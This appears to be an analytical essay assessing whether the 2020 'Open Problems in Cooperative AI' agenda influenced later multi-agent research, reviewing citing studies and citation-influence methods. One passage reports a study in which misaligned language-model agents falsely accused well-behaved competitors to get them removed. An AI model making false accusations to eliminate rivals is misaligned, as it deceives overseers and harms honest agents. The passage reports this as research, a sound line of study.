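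The paper cites the agenda in its first sentence, for the idea that joint action can benefit everyone involved. The mention is a passing one, since the sentence explains the idea without needing the reference. But the paper makes one of the agenda's problems much more precise. Dafoe and colleagues asked how to support bargaining "so as to yield high social welfare", without saying whose measure of welfare to use. Stastny and colleagues found that bargaining between agents can fail over this question.

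### Rules designed by a machine

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried something very close to the agenda's idea of having AI design an institution to suit people's wishes. In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the players. If the referee divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each player does better by keeping their coins.

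The AI's rule competed with three rules that people might defend. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three others have 2 each and contribute both. The 11 coins contributed are multiplied by 1.6, which makes a fund of 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
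| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the last rule, the richer player gets back only half of what they put in. In the first experiment, richer players did not learn to contribute more under this rule when the others had far fewer coins.

To design a better rule, the researchers recorded people's games and trained neural networks to imitate the players and their votes. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the most votes from the imitators. New groups of people tried it, and the researchers used the data from their games to improve the imitators for another round of training. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two referees and voted for the one they wanted in a last, paid game.

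| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when wealth was most unequal, and it won 47.4% of the vote there. The rule trained on rational players favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richer one stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Their results also appear in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

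The study can't answer the agenda's question of whether voters prefer transparent rules, because the players learned about each referee only from its payouts. The AI's rule has no memory and can be drawn as a simple chart, so a later study could show it to people before they vote.

Despite the close match, Koster and colleagues again cite the agenda only in passing, in a group of five works on the need to study people and agents together. Both papers also cite the AI Economist, a 2020 system that designed tax policies, so the idea was already in circulation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on auctions, taxes and other rules designed with machine learning. Five of its nine authors had worked on the 2022 study, so this line of research continues, but largely with the same people.

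### Who counts as independent?

Dafoe, the agenda's first author, co-wrote the paper on normative disagreement, and its acknowledgements thank Bachrach, another of the agenda's authors. The paper's other five authors all had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation separate from DeepMind. The study of AI-designed rules shares no author with the agenda, so it would look independent if only names were compared, but by employer and past co-authorship it is closer to the agenda's authors than the paper on normative disagreement is. Ten of its eleven authors worked at DeepMind, as did seven of the agenda's eight. Two of its authors, Koster and Matthew Botvinick, had also co-written a 2020 paper on conventions with four of the agenda's authors, Hughes, McKee, Graepel and Leibo.

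Neither paper is good evidence that the agenda reached anyone new. Dafoe co-wrote "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", and Koster's team could have heard about the agenda at work. Shared authors, shared employers and earlier joint papers are therefore worth recording separately.

Dafoe's involvement is no reason to discount the paper when judging whether the problem has become clearer. The paper did the most to clarify the bargaining problem, so a count should give totals with and without papers that share an author with "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". A group with no ties to either set of authors would have to test the flexible agents or improve on them before they became a sustained result.

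Even researchers with close ties to the agenda don't always cite it. Gillian Hadfield helped to organise the 2020 workshop and co-wrote the *Nature* comment, but a 2024 preprint she co-wrote, *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), doesn't list the agenda in its references. The preprint works on a problem that the agenda names: how agents can carry norms over to new partners.

The preprint's agents use GPT-4 and have to find out which authority a community obeys. An agent arrives as a newcomer in a farming village called Skymeadow, where one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts. They all ignore the chieftain if there is only one, or all obey the same one if there are several, and they criticise anyone who does otherwise.

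The newcomer's "normative module" checks whether the community would criticise each action the newcomer considers, and whether each chieftain would. It gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's. When all five villagers ignored the chieftain who recommended apples, the newcomer almost entirely stopped picking them, while an agent without the module kept picking many. When the villagers obeyed that chieftain, agents with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time. Each result is based on only three trials.

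Sarkar and colleagues describe these outcomes as more stable cooperation. But they told the agents that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, and the simulation contains no such benefit, so the experiment measures conformity. An agent with this skill would presumably follow a harmful authority just as readily if everyone else did.

### Language models sharing a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) let language-model agents work out their own rules. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit, so the agents can safely take 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone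 took and talk about it. Two other versions, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, use the same mathematics.

A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models in the main comparison never succeeded, and most of them usually exhausted the resource in the first month. All of these models are now old. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. When the agents could not communicate, the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more.

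The researchers also tried a reminder based on the question "What if everybody does that?", which they link to Kant. It lengthened survival by four months on average. However, the reminder stated the exact amount above which the stock would shrink, which was hard for many of the models to calculate. The improvement may therefore come more from being given this amount than from moral reasoning.

To motivate their paper, Piatti and colleagues cite the agenda and two other works for the need to make multi-agent systems safe, a point more about safety than cooperation. They cite the *Nature* comment instead for the claim that AI should cooperate with people at least as well as people cooperate with one another.

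Later research builds on GovSim, which had support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) re-examines its results. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) adds elections, in which candidates with personalities from altruistic to competitive propose policies and the other agents vote. It reports that elected leadership raised the groups' welfare by 55% and their survival time by 129%. But groups without leaders consisted only of neutral agents, and leaders could see everyone's catch before reporting it, so some of the gain could come from the candidates' personalities or this extra information instead of the voting. A comparison with unelected leaders helps to separate these effects.

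Faulkner and colleagues mention the agenda only in passing, citing it and two other works when they call their type of problem "widely addressed". Their team includes Leibo, who co-wrote the agenda, and Zhijing Jin, who co-wrote GovSim, so it isn't independent of either work.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) is a more independent test of reputation. It adapted the GovSim fishery and added two other competitions, one between marketing agents and one between chatbots. Agents could report others for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent permanently. Half the agents were either models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code or models instructed to win at any cost. The fine-tuned models falsely accused competitors without being trained to. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, the system removed well-behaved agents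 almost as fast as the others.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation as a reporter. If *v* of its reports prove valid and *f* prove false, its reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Reports from agents with low reputations are less likely to trigger a check. A dishonest agent can get around this by mixing true reports with false ones, so the best version increases the penalty with each false report. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report cuts a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and the second cuts it to 1/6. This version ranked first or second among five systems in 11 of 12 settings.

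That is almost exactly the comparison of reputation systems that the agenda asked for. But Ye and Steinhardt don't cite the agenda, so, as with commitment devices, one of the closest matches to its list is missing from the citing papers. They do cite the 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, which cites the agenda.

Other recent studies are relevant for their subjects rather than their citations. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents track reputations through written prompts, without a formula. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) names sanctions and reputation as topics for future work. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in GovSim, and its references include the papers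 on elections and on reputation by Ren's team.

Most of these studies prompt or fine-tune general-purpose models, whereas earlier researchers trained agents from scratch for one game. They also build on GovSim rather than on the 2021 and 2022 papers. Their questions come from much older research. Piatti's and Faulkner's teams both draw on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. *Institutional AI* (2026), which deals with collusion between language-model firms, traces the governance of such agents to work on "social laws" from 1995. Stastny and colleagues had suggested training agents that could discuss which principle of fairness to use. Language models seem well suited to this, but none of the newer studies here tests it.

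### A cluster that almost anything fits

Almost any study of a group of agents involves some rule or shared expectation, and so could count as work on institutions. GovSim, for example, clearly counts under the first half of one sentence in the agenda, but not under the second. The first half is a suggestion to explore "the space of distributed institutions that promote desirable global behaviours". Agents that agree on a catch limit have created an informal institution, and GovSim tests whether it lasts.

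The second half is a call for algorithms that can "predict which norms will have the best properties". GovSim contains no such algorithm, and the researchers did not give different norms to different groups to see which worked best, so on this reading it doesn't work on the problem.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, October 2026) fits even less well. Perrault and Wilder cite the agenda in passing, along with three other works, as an example of a "mechanism design" viewpoint, which focuses on how to encourage cooperation. They contrast this with their own question of why agents already cooperate. An agent that values its group for the group's own sake should help a copy of itself even when their rewards conflict, while one that helps because copies share its goals should stop. Perrault and Wilder tested current models in a simulated economy where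 agents must pay for their own upkeep, and found that the models behaved as they did for substantively different reasons. The "mechanism design" description suits the institutions cluster but is less fair to the whole agenda, which also covers how agents infer one another's goals and beliefs.

The next table applies both readings to the five citing papers. Under the narrow reading, a paper must match a specific request in the agenda.

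| Citing paper | Citation | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stastny and colleagues | Passing mention | Yes | Yes, bargaining that yields high welfare |
| Koster and colleagues | Passing mention | Yes | Yes, rules designed by AI |
| Piatti and colleagues | Motivational | Yes | No |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Passing mention | Yes | No |
| Perrault and Wilder | Passing mention | Barely | No |

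The broad reading raises the number of matches from two to five. In a full count, it could make institutions look like the agenda's most successful cluster only because that cluster is the easiest to match. The commitment entries are narrower, so comparing the two clusters would be unfair. Readers can reduce the problem by quoting the exact request each paper is supposed to answer and reporting the totals under both readings.

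The number of problem citations is zero whether the cluster is defined broadly or narrowly, because none of the five citing passages includes a statement that the paper is taking up one of the agenda's problems. The cluster's breadth affects only the judgment of what a paper works on.

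## Whether the citations show influence

Two of the closest matches to the agenda's list, the comparison of commitment devices by Tewolde and colleagues and the reputation system by Ye and Steinhardt, don't cite the agenda at all. Meanwhile, several papers that do cite it seem to have needed nothing from it. Anyone who wants to argue from citations to influence therefore has some work to do. The argument would go roughly like this:

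1. A paper cites the agenda for a problem on its list.
2. The citation reflects something the authors used in their research.
3. Without the agenda, they would have worked on something else.
4. So the agenda influenced their work.

Influence here means how much the agenda changed what people researched. By that definition, step 3 implies the conclusion by itself, and steps 1 and 2 matter only as evidence for it.

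Few of the papers get past step 1. Zhu and colleagues clearly do, Strouse and colleagues narrowly do, and none of the five citing papers on institutions does. A similar subject is weak evidence of influence unless the researchers draw the connection themselves, because a list of 18 broad problems will match plenty of papers by people who never looked at it, as the two uncited matches suggest. This standard may seem too strict for Koster and colleagues, who did almost exactly what the agenda proposed but cited it only in passing.

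### Did the authors use what they cited?

The largest survey on this question is by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. In 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015, and asked each about two references in their own paper. About 15% finished the survey, which gave 9,380 respondents and 17,154 references. Respondents rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices:

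| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without it |
| Minor | It affected a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion |
| Moderate | It affected an important part, such as an extra analysis |
| Major | It affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method |
| Very major | It motivated the entire project |

Among references that were not self-citations, 53.6% had a minor or very minor influence and 17.6% had a major or very major one. Only "very major" influence means the reference was the reason for the project, so fewer than 17.6% of citations had the kind of effect a research agenda is meant to have.

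The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 and 20.6% at 10,000. In many fields, though, the chance hardly varied between 0 and 100 citations, so counts in that range are a poor guide to influence.

These averages may not apply to the 2020 agenda. The survey covered 15 fields, including electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science, and it didn't examine research agendas separately. The 2020 agenda has no method to borrow, which gives it fewer ways to affect a paper, but it is meant to motivate whole projects. Its rate of influence could therefore be lower or higher than average.

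Authors might also exaggerate the influence of prestigious works. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this by showing a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited the reference. Low citation counts made respondents think less of a paper's quality, but the counts had no measurable effect on how much influence they reported. This suggests that respondents weren't exaggerating out of vanity, but the test would not detect authors who misremember where an idea came from.

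*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reports when authors found their references. Authors found 58.2% of them before the project or in its early stages, which included design and data collection. The other 42% or so came too late to affect the choice of problem. Authors rated the influence of references they found while drafting about one point lower on the five-point scale than that of references they knew before they started. A problem citation in a conclusion, like the one in the commitment games paper, could date from either stage.

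The evidence so far suggests that citations overstate influence, but outside readers can also miss influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that readers tend to classify a citation as rhetorical when authors don't make their use of the work obvious. The agenda could therefore have influenced papers that mention it only in passing more than they show.

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much useful earlier work researchers miss. It is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find earlier papers that would help a new project. To establish the correct answers, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 184 lead authors of 207 recent computer science papers which earlier works "did or could have" advanced their projects. Each project had one core question and several narrower ones. A language model drafted the questions and helped assemble the candidate papers.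 The lead authors then corrected the questions and judged each candidate.

The usual citation labels were a poor guide to which works authors credited. The labels "uses" and "extends" covered only 46.2% of the cited works credited for core questions and 34.0% of those credited for narrower ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better when given the full text of the finished paper and its reference list. On average, its suggestions covered 32.2% of the works credited for core questions, and in 28.0% of cases they included none of the key inspirations.

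In one project, on training agents with networks that communicate in brief pulses, the authors said that two papers they hadn't cited had influenced their work. They said that two papers they had cited, on nearly the same subject, had not.

The words "could have" allowed authors to credit a paper they had never seen during the project, if they now thought it would have helped. They also credited 85.1% of the cited candidates for the narrower questions. That rate looks far higher than the survey's, but a model had already picked out those candidates as likely inspirations. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that readers can't identify useful ideas from a finished paper, but much weaker evidence about which ideas the authors used.

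Both studies leave the second step open for the agenda. Someone would have to ask the citing authors, and apparently nobody has.

### Would they have worked on something else?

Even if researchers read the agenda early and took a problem from it, they might have found the same problem without it.

Some researchers who cite "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" were already working on related problems before it appeared. Conitzer, for example, published a paper in 2006 on computing the best strategy to commit to. Dafoe and colleagues cite that paper in their agenda, so Conitzer's work clearly influenced the agenda before the agenda could influence Conitzer. Strouse and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also built on work that predates the agenda.

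Some of the later work continued a trend that was already under way in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues wrote that year that research on learning in groups of agents "seems to be naturally reorienting" towards games of common interest, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. They also noted growth in mixed-motive research, on subjects such as alliances and taxes.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" aimed to start conversations between fields "which are otherwise not happening". It could therefore matter even if nobody changed topic, provided that machine learning researchers began to use more economics and political science. Older research on a topic doesn't rule out this kind of influence. It can be tested by looking at what later papers cite, and the evidence so far is mixed. Zhu and colleagues use a good deal of economics and cite the paper, but Christoffersen and colleagues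 used the economics of incentives without citing it.

Language models are another possible explanation. Since about 2023, researchers have had cheap, general-purpose agents to experiment on, and companies have begun to deploy them. Both changes encourage research on how agents negotiate, keep promises and share resources, and create more papers that need a general reference on cooperation. Research on the problems the agenda describes and citations of the agenda would then rise together, even if neither affected the other.

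This is a better explanation of why people study groups of agents than of why some of those people study commitment rather than speed or cost. But a rival research agenda also covered commitment.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, eleven months before the finished version of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". It concerns how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, with disastrous results. It has sections on credible commitment and peaceful bargaining, covers agents that can inspect each other's workings, and introduces the subject with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

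One of its examples, from the political scientist Robert Powell, shows how close the two texts are. Two countries dispute a territory, and war would be costly for both. If they agree on each side's chance of winning, they can draw lots with the same odds and avoid those costs. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, one has a 60% chance of winning, and war costs each side 2. On average, fighting gives them 4 and 2, while drawing lots gives them 6 and 4. Rational countries therefore need some other reason to fight. Clifton thinks the most plausible reasons are that they can't commit to the settlement, or that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

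Dafoe and colleagues trace failures of cooperation to the same two problems and cite the same political scientists, Powell and James Fearon. It would be hard to tell from a later paper on credible commitment whether its authors had read one agenda, the other, or only Fearon. For example, Dafoe co-wrote the paper on normative disagreement by Stastny and colleagues, but the other five authors had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so the problem could have come from either agenda.

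It is also unclear which text came first. Dafoe and colleagues first drafted "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" in August 2019, before Clifton's text appeared, and they don't mention Clifton's in their footnote on similar work.

They do mention Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, a short paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises on priorities for American computing research. It came out shortly before the finished agenda and calls for AI systems that understand people's preferences, predict others' behaviour and respect norms. One of its questions is what an AI system should do for someone who eats a candy bar today but thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow, since a system that learns only from behaviour will recommend more candy. The paper also asks what kinds of markets and rules would suit an economy of AI systems. Like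 the agenda, it covers understanding and institutions, but it doesn't discuss commitment devices.

Several groups made similar proposals within a year, so someone would probably have made the case for the field without Dafoe and colleagues. Supporters of the agenda can answer that making the case wasn't enough. Bertino and colleagues recommended a federally funded research programme, whereas Dafoe, his colleagues and their allies had a workshop, an article in *Nature* and a foundation within six months. This is probably the best argument for the agenda's influence, although much of the credit would then go to the organisers rather than the text.

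This test can also miss the influence of texts that overlap. Suppose an author read both Clifton's agenda and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", and either would have been enough to interest them in commitment. Without one of the two, they would still have done the same research, so by this test neither had any influence, although together they clearly did. It also helps to ask whether an agenda changed when or how the research was done. If it brought a project forward by two years, or led researchers to test mixed motives rather than a shared reward, it made a difference even if the topic would have been the same.

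### Influence without a citation

The argument can also fail in the other direction, when the agenda affects research whose authors never cite it.

Funding is the most obvious way the agenda could have influenced later research. The agenda by Dafoe and colleagues inspired the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose grants pay for research by people who may not have read the agenda. Several of Tewolde's co-authors had support from the foundation. To credit the agenda with their paper, one would have to show that the foundation depended on the agenda and that the paper depended on the foundation. If each is 50% likely and they are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both are true.

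Influence through training shows up even less in citations. A student who learns the agenda's four headings at a summer school will probably cite whatever newer text was on the reading list. Later works can get the credit this way, as when Ye and Steinhardt cite the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which cites the 2020 agenda.

Finally, an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". If this happened to the agenda, citations would understate its influence. It would be hard to detect, because most of the agenda's terms were common before 2020. A researcher who uses "mixed motives" without a citation could have learned the term from the agenda or from a game theory course.

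Kim and colleagues found that authors hadn't cited 43.6% of the works they credited for the narrower questions. Of the uncited works, 67.8% had no references in common with the authors' own paper, so tracing shared references wouldn't have found them either. The 43.6% includes works that could have helped but didn't necessarily do so, so it is probably much higher than the true rate of uncited influence.

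A paper can influence work that doesn't cite it, but a claim of uncited influence needs other evidence, such as a grant record, a course syllabus, or an author's account of where the idea came from. If the lack of a citation were itself treated as evidence of deep influence, no citation record could count against the influence of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI".

### Which cluster did the agenda help most?

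Even a complete count of citing papers could give the wrong answer about whether the agenda had influence. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 papers cite the agenda and someone has also sorted the wider field of research on groups of agents by topic.

| | Understanding | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the agenda | 60 | 40 |
| Share of the 200 citing papers | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the wider field | 25% | 3% |
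| Citing papers expected from the field's shares | 50 | 6 |
| Share of citing papers ÷ share of field | 1.2 | 6.7 |

More of the citing papers are about understanding than about any other topic, but understanding is also a very common topic in the field. A random sample of 200 papers from the field would include about 50 on understanding and only about 6 on commitment. The 40 citing papers on commitment are therefore far more than expected, and commitment exceeds its expected number by a much larger ratio than understanding does.

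They still don't show that the agenda caused any of this research. Suppose the field contains 10,000 papers, of which 2,500 are on understanding and 300 on commitment. Then 2.4% of the papers on understanding cite the agenda, compared with 13.3% of those on commitment. Perhaps researchers on understanding have several good surveys to cite, while those on commitment have few general references, so they cite the agenda. The ratio could be 6.7 even if all 300 commitment papers would have been written without the agenda and 40 of them simply added a reference to it.

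The ratio can also fall when influence rises. Suppose the agenda, through grants and summer schools, leads people to write another 300 papers on commitment that don't cite it. Papers on commitment would then make up 600 of the field's 10,300 papers, or 5.8%, and the ratio would drop from 6.7 to 3.4.

The ratio is also less reliable when the base share is small. If a second reader used a slightly broader definition and put commitment at 5% of the field instead of 3%, its ratio would fall to 4. Adding the same two points to the share for understanding would only lower its ratio from 1.2 to 1.1. None of these figures allow for sampling error.

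The ratio is still useful for deciding what to investigate. A ratio of 6.7 needs an explanation, and the researchers who wrote those 40 papers would be the first people to ask.

### Studies that could show more

Interviews would be the easiest improvement. The interviewer should first ask where the project came from and only then mention the agenda, because people who hear its name first may fit their account to it. The interviewer should then ask when each author first read the agenda and what they would have done without it. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked about two references per paper so that they could compare answers from the same person. An interviewer could do the same with the agenda and another reference, since an author who tends to credit sources generously will do so for both.

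Co-authors should answer separately. When Kim and colleagues compared co-authors of a single paper, those who marked about seven works per question picked only 43 to 60% of the works the first author had credited. Old grant proposals and dated notes would help settle such differences. The interviews should also include people who work on the agenda's problems without citing it, because only they can reveal uncited influence.

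Even careful interviews rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without the agenda. Comparing papers from before and after 2020 avoids this. Researchers could match problems on the agenda's list with similar problems that it left out, then see which grew faster. Suppose papers on the listed problems rose from 40 in 2018–2019 to 100 in 2023–2024, while papers on the matched problems rose from 50 to 110, a factor of 2.2. At that rate, papers on the listed problems would have risen to only 88. Researchers could then attribute at most about 12 papers to the agenda, assuming that nothing else favoured the listed problems.

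That assumption is shaky because Dafoe and colleagues presumably listed problems that they expected to become important, and research on them may grow faster for the same reasons they were listed. Language models have also made some subjects, such as negotiation, much easier to study than others. The starting date is imprecise too. The workshop statement with the same four headings went to potential co-organisers in June 2020, and the authors had presented their ideas at seminars before the agenda came out, so those ideas could already have influenced some of the "before" papers.

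Matching authors as well as topics would help. If someone who cites the agenda for commitment had published on commitment in 2015, the agenda didn't introduce them to it. The case for influence is much stronger if they had worked only on two-player games of pure conflict until 2020 and then switched to commitment, especially if similar researchers who never came across the agenda didn't switch.

The foundation's grants offer a cleaner comparison. If the foundation kept reviewers' scores, researchers could compare proposals just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. These proposals should be about equally good, so a large difference in what the two groups of applicants did next would probably be due to the money. Some rejected applicants will have found other funding and done the project anyway, and the comparison needs to include them.

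The groups would be small, since the 2024 PhD programme chose only 16 fellows. If 13 of them and 8 of the 16 best rejected applicants went on to work on cooperation, the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining several years would help. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of the foundation's money. Someone would still have to ask the founders and donors whether they would have started the foundation without the agenda.
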